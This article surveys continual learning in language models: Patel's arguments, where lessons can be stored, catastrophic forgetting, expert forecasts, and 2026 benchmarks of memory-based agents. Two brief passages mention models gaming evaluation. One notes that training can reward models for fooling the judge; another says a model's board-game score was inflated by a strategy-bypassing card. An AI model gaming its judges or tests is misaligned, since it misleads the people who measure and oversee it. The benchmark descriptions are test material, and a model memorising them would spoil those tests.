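# Continual learning: whether and how AI models will learn on the job

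## Patel's question and where a model can keep what it learns

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience without losing the useful abilities it already had. People do this in any job they hold for long, but the large language models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT mostly do not. A developer trains such a model on a very large body of text and then on practice tasks. This training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer ships a new version, so even handling a million customer complaints does not change them.

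Dwarkesh Patel, a writer who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, raised this problem under "New training techniques" in *Questions about the Future of AI*, a long list of open problems he published in April 2025. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, gives a model a general understanding, which Patel compares to that of a person who has skimmed every textbook ever written. In-context learning lets a model adapt to the text in front of it without any change to its weights. Patel calls it pure short-term memory, gone after each use. He calls the gap between the two a "missing middle" because models have no equivalent of the months in which a new employee becomes good at the job.

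Patel wondered whether developers would fill the gap with a new kind of training, in which a model updates its weights by reflecting on feedback or writing its own practice problems. Each skill might need its own training setup, such as a phone conversation simulator for a call-center agent, or one general procedure might work for all skills. Patel also asked what a good benchmark for this kind of learning would look like. The last entry is about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt, and whether the inefficiency of training matters if models learn efficiently enough in context.

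The waste is large. In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood (a token is a word or a piece of one), while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is about fifty thousand to a million or more times as many. But a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so inefficiency in training may be tolerable. It is harder to excuse in learning on the job, because a single job supplies so little data. A small firm might give a new hire a few hundred corrections in the first half year, and a model that needs millions of examples could learn almost nothing from them.

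### A hundred hours of podcast tools

In the April list, Patel had already complained of building small applications for the podcast and being unable to give them feedback that made them better over time. Patel explained the problem two months later in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Patel reports spending probably more than a hundred hours on language-model tools for post-production. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, picked out clips to post, and drafted essays with Patel passage by passage. All of this is short, self-contained language work, which models should do best, but Patel rated the results 5 out of 10.

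The lack of improvement troubled Patel more than the rating itself. When he worked on an essay with the model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs would be bad. He would then rewrite a paragraph from scratch and show it to the model, and its suggestions would be good from then on. But the model lost this grasp of his style when the session ended. Patel's human editors had become very good without anyone building them a training program for each part of the work. They had noticed small things, thought about what the audience responded to, and adjusted. Patel therefore kept paying a person to do transcripts that Claude 4 Opus could technically do, and pushed back his forecast for AGI.

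Patel argues largely by analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening, and adjusting. Patel imagines a different method, in which a student makes one attempt and, at the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. However good the notes become, no student learns to play from them, because part of the skill consists of adjustments too fine to put into words. Patel thinks rewriting a model's instructions after each failure has the same limitation.

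The analogy fits physical skills better than the work Patel wanted done. The student in the story has never played the saxophone, whereas a model that cleans up transcripts already writes fluently. The model is more like a trained saxophonist learning a new band's style, whom a page of notes would help somewhat. Zvi Mowshowitz also objects, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, the model can build itself tools, and the user can restart it from the same state as many times as needed.

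Patel's hundred hours show that one motivated user found no practical way to make corrections last in the first half of 2025, but not that no way existed. He did the rating himself, and he did not test how a model would do if given the same record of feedback that the editors had absorbed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under the essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve these particular tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy feature. (Fine-tuning is further training that changes a trained model's weights. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions with higher reward more likely.) Greenblatt also thought that on most useful tasks the models of the time fell short for other reasons, such as being poor at carrying out long pieces of work.

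Mowshowitz attributed part of the result to how Patel had built the tools. If a few paragraphs of Patel's prose are enough to make the model helpful, a user can start every session with a file of such examples. This answer seems right for style, but it is less convincing for the editors' sense of what an audience likes, because nobody has a file of examples of that ready.

### Context, memory and weights

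An application built on a language model could keep what it learns on the job in three places: the context window, external memory and the model's weights. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. External memory consists of notes, files or records that are stored outside the weights and come back into the context later. Both depend on the harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its actions and stores its notes. The weights change only through training.

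*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, covers the possibilities with a single update rule:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(old weights, old stored state, experience)

In symbols, (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ). Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores from one task to the next, and U is the procedure that turns experience e into a change. Experience includes records of what the system did and what happened, along with any feedback or reward. A memory system changes only s, yielding (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), plain fine-tuning changes only θ, yielding (θₙ₊₁, sₙ), and some systems change both. The context window has no term because nothing in it outlasts the session unless some procedure copies it into s or θ. Patel's essay sessions therefore ended where they started, at (θₙ, sₙ), even though the model had visibly adapted during them.

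Suppose an editor uses a model to help clean up an interview. The guest said, with some stumbling, that the team scaled the data first. The model changes this to say the team "prioritized dataset expansion." The editor restores the guest's plain words and cuts only the stumbles.

While that correction remains in the context window, the model's next paragraphs will probably follow it, without any training and without anyone having to state a rule. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the context window as the fastest place to put information and also the most volatile. Even a window of a million tokens eventually fills up, and models use long contexts unevenly, so a correction from far back may have little effect. Context also takes up a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates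 that Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of context, while its weights amount to less than a tenth of a bit for each token of training text.

When the window fills up, the harness can use compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. The summary of the editor's session might keep "prefers light edits" but lose the reason, which was to preserve the guest's voice. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo a hard-won optimization after compaction because the explanation for it was missing from the summary.

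The harness can write the correction to external memory so that it survives the session. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this with the weights frozen. After each edit, the program counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between the model's draft and the user's version. If the count exceeds a set tolerance, the program prompts the model to describe the preference that would explain the edit, and stores the description with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, the program finds the most similar earlier ones, has the model merge their stored preferences into one, and adds the result to the prompt. Months later, the editor's correction might appear there as "keep the speaker's own wording; remove only false starts," a note the editor can read and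 fix if it is wrong.

In tests of 200 rounds each on summaries and emails, this system needed less editing than the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried. GPT-4 simulated the user, working from preferences the researchers had written beforehand, such as "bullet points" or "no closing." Because these preferences started as phrases, they could be recovered as phrases. The result therefore supports Mowshowitz on preferences that can be put into words, but it does not address the saxophone problem.

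Training the correction into the weights is more complicated. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) observe that users often cannot list their preferences in a prompt and may not even be aware of them. They fine-tune the model on a log of many edits, and the same edit can be used in several ways. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, or to prefer it to the draft, or it can be trained with reinforcement learning to reduce the size of the edits users make. The choice matters if the editor was in a hurry and fixed only the worst phrase. Imitation would then teach the model to produce half-repaired sentences, while the comparison with the draft assumes only that the edit was an improvement.

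A lesson stored in the weights needs no retrieval and takes up no room in the context. Hou and colleagues rate recall from the weights as the most stable, but also as needing the most resources to write. Gao and colleagues avoided fine-tuning for three reasons. Training a separate model for each of millions of users would be very expensive, further training can void the results of the safety tests a developer runs before release, and training a model on one user's edits may make it worse at everything else.

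### Catastrophic forgetting

This danger is called catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, and training on a new task changes those weights to reduce errors on that task. If the training data doesn't include the old tasks, nothing keeps the weights at values that work for them.

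Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, give a small, clear demonstration. They trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the experiment with replay, which mixes old material into new training. Before each new task they froze a copy of the model, had the copy generate examples of the tasks it already knew, and trained on these alongside the new ones:

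total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replayed examples

The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and λ is the weight given to the old material. Replay eliminated the forgetting, and the researchers didn't have to store any old examples.

Researchers usually describe a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the retention of old ones. Marek and colleagues argue that this trade-off is less fixed than usually described, and depends on whether training includes a signal to preserve the old behavior and whether the model has spare capacity. They took models with 6 million weights, trained mainly on English, and fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly at capacity, and every gain in Spanish made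 its English worse.

These are tiny models, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pre-training have greatly reduced forgetting. Its evidence is that developers already train large models in several very different stages, and the later stages would destroy what the models learned in the earlier ones if forgetting were as severe as in the old experiments. But Hou and colleagues cite work on models of 1 to 7 billion weights in which forgetting during fine-tuning grew worse with size. Some of the knowledge that seems lost may also be recoverable. In several studies it was still in the network, and a little retraining brought it back.

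A system can forget even when its weights stay fixed. In an external memory, stale notes pile up and crowd out good ones, and a new instruction can displace an old one that still mattered. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures such losses in prompts, memories and weights with the same metric, backward transfer. This is the accuracy on each earlier task at the end of the whole sequence minus the accuracy just after the system learned that task, averaged over those tasks. A negative value means the system has forgotten. GEPA, one of the methods tested, only rewrites the model's instructions. It raised accuracy on questions about financial reports by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after a further round on biology.

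Backward transfer measures what a learner loses. To measure what it gains from experience, a tester can run the same system on the same tasks twice, once keeping its experience from earlier tasks (stateful) and once wiping that experience before each task (stateless). The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. This partly provides the benchmark Patel asked for in April 2025, because it separates learning on the job from ability the model already had. A strong model that scores 80 in both runs has a gain of zero, while a weaker one that scores 40 stateless and 55 stateful has a gain of 15.

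## Arguments over whether it is needed and when it will come

Patel's trouble with his podcast tools led him to the broader claim that AI will not replace office workers until it can learn on the job. In the June 2025 essay, he argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, question their own failures and get a little better each time they practice a task, and less because of raw intelligence. Current models cannot do this, because users can only keep rewriting the models' instructions. A model may therefore do many parts of a job fairly well and still be unable to hold it. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

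In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) illustrates the first step with a dinner conversation. A biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answers that it is impractical for a lab to build a training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides, and then another for its next small task, because workers handle a hundred such tasks a day and the tasks change from day to day.

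In the December essay, Patel also takes AI companies' spending as a sign that they expect models to keep learning poorly on the job. Developers were paying an industry of suppliers for reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practices tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon teach themselves on the job, since people do not rehearse every program they might one day use, and that if models will not, human-level AI is not imminent.

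He considers two replies. Some people say the practice only has to produce an automated AI researcher, whose copies would then work out how machines can learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. He adds that such a researcher would have no use for PowerPoint skills. Others say it is cheaper to teach a skill once in training than again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

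The dilemma is weaker because it leaves out timing. A developer that expects models to learn on the job in 2030 still has products to sell before then, and practice environments can pay for themselves by that time. The spending suggests that developers did not expect the ability within about a year, but it is poor evidence about the next five years.

### Whether existing methods are enough

The 25% estimate was a reply to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers whom Patel interviewed in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025). Bricken argued that even if progress stalled, developers could automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on each of them. Douglas agreed, arguing that the salaries paid for this work would easily justify the effort. This approach makes sense for tasks that thousands of firms share, but in effect it would also mean building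 the pipeline for the macrophages, which makes much less sense for a task that exists in a single lab.

Bricken also doubted that people learn with as little help as Patel supposes. Someone who has never opened Photoshop would want to watch a demonstration before editing a photo, and managers and teachers give far more feedback than we notice. Size may also matter. Bricken compared a language model that has 2 trillion weights with a human brain, which has perhaps 30 to 300 trillion synapses, and noted that larger models learn from fewer examples, though he did not know how to convert synapses into weights. Douglas conceded that nobody had evidence of models learning as fast as people.

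Even so, Douglas expected learning on the job to start within a year or two, and thought the obstacles were more social than technical. Patel disagreed, saying that nobody at his podcast had forbidden the tools, but they were not good enough. Douglas thought models would become excellent at the podcast's work if they were trained on it with reinforcement learning, but users had no way to set up that training. Even a developer would struggle to interpret the feedback. For example, Douglas sometimes closes a coding suggestion that is 90% right and copies out the part he wanted, and a system that recorded this as a failure would learn the wrong lesson. He left open whether notes in the model's context would be enough or its weights would have to change.

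Mowshowitz disputes the 25% estimate from the employer's point of view. Firms spend years and large sums training people, and in many jobs a new employee brings in no net profit for years. A firm has little reason to invest like this in a model that a better one will soon replace. If progress stopped, the investment would become worthwhile, and firms would also reorganize work around what the models can do. Nobody can check Patel's estimate, because progress did not stop, but Mowshowitz identifies a real weakness in it, which is the assumption that firms would go on using stalled models much as they did in 2025.

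Patel put a version of the dilemma to Anthropic's chief executive in the interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic builds varied practice environments to make a model generalize, not to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to produce the same kind of generalization as it spreads from math contests to many other tasks. If he is right, practice in Excel is not pointless, because it also helps a model learn the next program.

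Amodei granted that the amount of data models need is a puzzle, but guessed that it does not matter. He placed pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts from random weights while a baby's brain already has structure. He placed in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and said that models adapt very well within a context of a million tokens. He has also said he doubts that continual learning is necessary, and has suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

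One dispute is over why AI models have not taken over more work if they are so capable. Amodei says large companies adopt even an easy product slowly because it has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope." He points out that companies hire people all the time, even though new hires, unlike AI models, cannot read the firm's entire message history in minutes or be copied if they turn out well. By Amodei's own figures, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, to between 9 and 10 billion dollars. That growth does not fit very well with either slow adoption or useless models, but customers can spend that much on help with tasks without handing over whole jobs.

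### Whether models need an addition or a replacement

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and another of Patel's guests, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents that work like employees. He listed the lack of continual learning as one of several gaps, along with weak computer use. He compared a model's session to a person's waking day. When the person sleeps, the brain seems to distill the day into something lasting, whereas a model starts its next session with an empty context.

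Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described a more basic problem to Patel in November 2025. He said that models generalize dramatically worse than people do, and that fixing this will take new research as well as more computing power. He envisions a system that would start out like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little, and would learn each profession by working in it.

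Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, rejects language models even as a starting point. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a learner must be able to tell in the normal course of its life whether an action was good, which reward makes possible in reinforcement learning. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but nothing that happens afterwards shows it what it should have said. If the user reacts unexpectedly, the model does not change.

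Patel objected that a model had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it apparently had the goal of solving problems, and developers could build on that. Sutton replied that mathematics involves calculation, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. He granted that developers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later. In practice, he said, researchers who start that way struggle to abandon that approach, and methods that scale better overtake theirs.

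Sutton's complaint about goals fits pre-training well, but by then developers were also rewarding models for finishing tasks. His point about surprise is stronger, because it holds for any model whose weights stay fixed after release. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes.

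By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said that all learning is continual and that the field is odd for needing a special name for it. He now credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." The founders reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction. The same could be said of a workplace, which keeps changing after training ends. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

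Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a narrower and more exact argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, watches another network learn the Atari game Breakout. The other network starts with random weights and updates them as it plays, becoming an expert after a million rounds. The transformer learns to predict the other network's moves. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play.

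The transformer only has to choose similar moves to imitate a player of fixed skill, but to imitate the learner it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity, since its own weights do not change. Byrnes considers this practically impossible, because the only realistic way to find out what a learning algorithm will learn is to run it, and a developer who runs it is no longer relying on imitation.

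Byrnes thinks long context windows and notes fail for the same reason. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the books, because each concept depends on several others and the model would have to make sense of them all again for every token it writes. A commenter objected that the model can put a new insight into words and build on those words at the next step, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it finds easy to use. Byrnes replied that such notes would only add to the textbooks. Nobody had run the experiment to test either view.

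Even if Byrnes is right, his argument does not rule out systems that keep training a language model's weights after release. He doubts those too, but treats them as a separate matter. The argument is also most convincing for whole new fields of knowledge. Byrnes thinks a model can do a day-long programming task by recombining what it has already read, with no real learning. Much of what Patel's editors picked up may also be recombination, since pacing, humor and audience taste are familiar ideas and only their combination is new.

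### A gap of degree

Patel had argued in a June essay that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning because someone must build a practice environment for each skill, and that it sounded very hard for a model to build its own. In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt replied that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, from a colleague's comment or their own check, and then adjusting. He said developers could use reinforcement learning in the same way, but it would work less well for models than this process does for people. Models judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for fooling the judge, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt thinks both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

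A difference of degree can still determine whether a system is useful, because a single employer can supply only a limited number of corrections. Greenblatt's point matters more for the forecast, because steady improvement could close such a gap without a breakthrough.

He also gives a calculation that shows how high the human standard is. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected developers to reach training runs of 10²⁷ soon:

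10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

A model that learned as much from each operation as a person does would be vastly superhuman by the end of such a run. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it can match the best human learners.

If other weaknesses often hold models back first, as Greenblatt also maintained, models should be able to become much more useful without any progress in continual learning. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) offers a way to check this. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's.

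The projects are separate commissions, so an agent cannot raise its score by getting to know a client. A large rise in scores would support Greenblatt, since it would have to come from something other than learning on the job. It would not refute Patel, who accepted that models might do many separate tasks fairly well and doubted only that they could hold a job. An employee six months into a job relies on many things nobody has written down, whereas a freelancer can work from a brief that says what the client wants. To test Patel's claim, someone would have to measure how much an agent improves over, say, fifty projects in a row for the same client, with the client's comments after each.

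### Forecasts and what they count as success

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He also gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against him on both dates.

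Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied under the same essay that learning on the job was their only serious disagreement. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers by about early 2028 and then speed up research so much that an advance that seems due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. *AI 2027* describes an earlier, crude version in which a developer fine-tunes its model on new data from real work every week and eventually every day. The four-year gap between the two forecasts thus depends largely on whether AI that cannot yet learn like a person could discover how to do so. Patel called this implausible in December.

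By then Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, a range that includes his earlier date. He expected a developer to release something called continual learning in 2026, and compared this to GPT-3, which demonstrated in-context learning long before it worked well. He did not expect the first company to pull far ahead, because he thought rivals would soon imitate the first version and each additional copy of a model at work would teach its developer less than the ones before. He also predicted that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning but would still find something else missing. He defines AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work, and expects it within a decade or two.

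The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues for earlier dates. Models already store vast knowledge in their weights and can hold hundreds of pages in context, and they lack only a way to move information from context into the weights. Recent research suggests that such a method may be close. The argument holds only if the new methods still work in much larger models and no other major obstacle appears.

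| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | May 2025 | Within one or two years | Learning on the job starts to happen |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% by the end of 2028 | The same ability as in Patel's bet |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About ten years | Agents that work like employees |
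| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people |
| Patel | December 2025 | Another 5 to 10 years | Human-level continual learning |
| Amodei | February 2026 | 90% within ten years | A "country of geniuses in a data center" |

Douglas's forecast, which runs until May 2027, is the easiest to meet. A product that reliably carried a user's corrections from one week to the next would arguably be enough, and it could still fall far short of Patel's video editor. Amodei thinks his country of geniuses might not need continual learning, so his forecast doesn't say when continual learning will arrive. Greenblatt's median for when AI's effects become extreme was also around 2032, but he expected automated AI research to come before human-level learning. Someone could therefore accept Patel's date for learning on the job and still expect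 much of the upheaval to come earlier.

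## Experiments with memory kept outside the model

Patel's saxophone analogy implies that notes cannot replace practice. In 2026, several research groups tested how much notes and other records can improve the performance of a language model whose weights stay fixed. Most measured the gain by comparing stateful and stateless runs.

### Five ways to carry a lesson forward

Suppose an agent answering questions about an unfamiliar database discovers that prices for electronics are in cents, while all other prices are in dollars. It will need this fact again. The simplest memory system keeps every query, result and piece of feedback in the context window, and the model has to find the relevant line when it needs it. A shorter alternative is a notepad, a set of notes that the model updates at each step and the harness puts at the start of the next step's context. The fact about cents is then available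 later only if the model wrote it down.

Mem0, a memory program for AI agents, makes this selection automatically. It extracts facts from each step, stores them, and later retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the current task. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every task. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex continue one long conversation and rely on compaction, so the summary has to include the fact about cents.

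### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) compared these systems in *Continual Learning Bench* on six kinds of work: querying a database, fixing bugs in two software projects, forecasting furniture sales, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival from a series of medical studies, and playing poker. Each series of tasks has a hidden structure that a model cannot know from its training but can work out from experience, such as a poker opponent who never folds. They did not build the series from existing test questions, because solving one of those rarely helps with the next. Two or three experts checked that each task was realistic and that experience should help.

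In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The researchers disguised the column names, so that "vrf," for example, marks a verified purchase. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers the layout of the database can score much higher on later questions.

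After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They put updated prices for electronics in a new column but keep the old one, so a query the agent remembers from before the migration still runs without an error but returns an outdated price. Other columns are split or lose some of their data. The agent has to notice which of its remembered facts are out of date and keep the rest.

The researchers ran nearly every system five times on each task with its memory intact, and once with its memory wiped before each question. To compare gains across tasks with different scales, they divide each gain by the room for improvement:

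normalized gain = (stateful score − stateless score) ÷ (maximum score − stateless score)

Suppose an agent answers every question correctly, using twelve queries per question without memory and nine with it. Its scores are 0.2 and 0.4, and the maximum is 1:

(0.4 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

With memory, this agent achieved a quarter of the improvement available to it. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more on the real task, averaging about 0.55 with memory and 0.21 without, a normalized gain of 43.6%.

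Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history had the highest average gain across all six tasks, at 25.4%. ACE gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. The table shows results for the two models that the researchers paired with several kinds of memory.

| Model | Memory | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Compaction (Claude Code) | 23.9% | $38.60 |
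| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Compaction (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Systems built to manage memory brought no clear benefit over plain history on these tasks. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms them, which is somewhat stronger than the figures support. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full history are level, and their margins of error are about 6 and 9 points. Claude Code is 1.5 points behind full history with the same model, and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, which has slightly different figures, shows the two tied. ACE cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model, for less than half the gain.

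The length of the tasks probably helped plain history, because a history that fits in the context window loses nothing, while a summary or a set of notes always leaves something out. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) says that these medium-length tasks may not have been long enough to expose the limits of plain history.

### When memory makes things worse

In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won about 115 big blinds over 120 hands (a big blind is the larger of the game's two compulsory bets). With the notepad wiped before every hand, it won 317, so keeping its notes reduced its winnings by nearly two-thirds. The opponent's style changed four times during the series, which may explain part of the reduction, since advice for beating a player who never folds is wrong for one who folds too often.

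Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to wrong early beliefs about the database, even after being told their answers were wrong. In the sales task, one agent instead changed its beliefs too readily. It decided that it had forecast too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its score fell slightly, it decided that it had now forecast too few, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The feedback was a single score for 75 forecasts, so the agent could not tell whether this one was too high or too low. A person might have chosen a forecast in between.

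Another agent had a notepad and was working through 20 medical studies. The fifteenth did not record patients' family history, education or cognitive test results, so the agent needed evidence from earlier studies that did, which it had already seen, to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups. Instead, it decided that those groups belonged to some other study and submitted the same three survival rates for all of them. The information was already in words, but the agent failed to see that it applied, which is a different problem from the one Patel describes.

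Gain can also be misleading on its own. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system on the medical studies but still had the lowest score, because it had done so badly without memory.

### Newer models and a board game

The newest model in these tests, Claude Opus 4.7, dates from April 2026, and the public leaderboard listed no newer models in late November. According to Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, Anthropic used the benchmark at the release of Claude Fable to show that Fable beat systems based on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic had trained Fable to draw general rules from experience and manage its own memory. But Fable is also a stronger model overall, so its gain may be no larger than theirs.

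In its June 2026 announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that saving notes in files improved the model's performance at Slay the Spire, a deck-building game, three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. The comparison covers only one game, which Anthropic chose.

Better evidence comes from *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test by the independent research group Epoch AI that uses an obscure board game models are unlikely to have memorized. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times, taking notes as it goes. Each game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the model's score in a separate run, where it gets only two games and has to do its best immediately.

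In July 2026, models reached about as many objectives with ten games as with two, or fewer, which fits the weak results for notepads in Asawa's benchmark. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models reached two or three more. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models take better notes. So at least some of the failures in the spring were due to the models of the time rather than to note-taking itself.

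There are reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Epoch also tried giving models 18 games, but stopped in September because the extra games made little difference. Learning from notes seems to have leveled off early, at least in the models available by then. An outside audit in July found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wants to know whether models will do this unprompted. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped partly because of a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, so Epoch banned the card to keep the test from depending on finding a single trick.

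The game results also show that keeping more history is not always better. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the limit of the context window, while Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. *SCLATE* (2026), which tests ten models with several harnesses and memory systems, likewise finds that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. Results for a memory system tested with one model may therefore not hold for another.

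### A head start on research problems

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting road traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. Each agent had half an hour per problem. In one run it kept its conversation, code and files from problem to problem, and in a matching run it started every problem with a clean workspace. The researchers scored all solutions on hidden data, out of a maximum of 100 points.

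A quarter of the way to the deadline, the agents with experience led the fresh agents by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. The main difference was how quickly they got started. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner when its earlier work was available, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6 minutes sooner. An agent scores zero until it submits something, so much of the early lead probably comes from fresh agents that had not yet submitted anything. When the researchers discounted both the earlier start and the quality of the first solution, the agents with experience did slightly worse than the fresh ones, so experience did not make them better at improving a solution.

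There was some sign that learning accumulated. In the artificially generated series, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later problem than on the first. A faster start is also worth money to anyone who pays for computing time, but it matters less to an employer who cares only about the final result and can wait half an hour.

Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent whose final solutions clearly improved, by 7.6 points. The stronger Opus 5 lost 0.9 points. In the board game, by contrast, newer models gained more from experience. The results probably differ because Opus 5 could already solve most of these problems well in the time allowed, so experience had little to add, whereas general ability is not enough to know how to play an obscure game.

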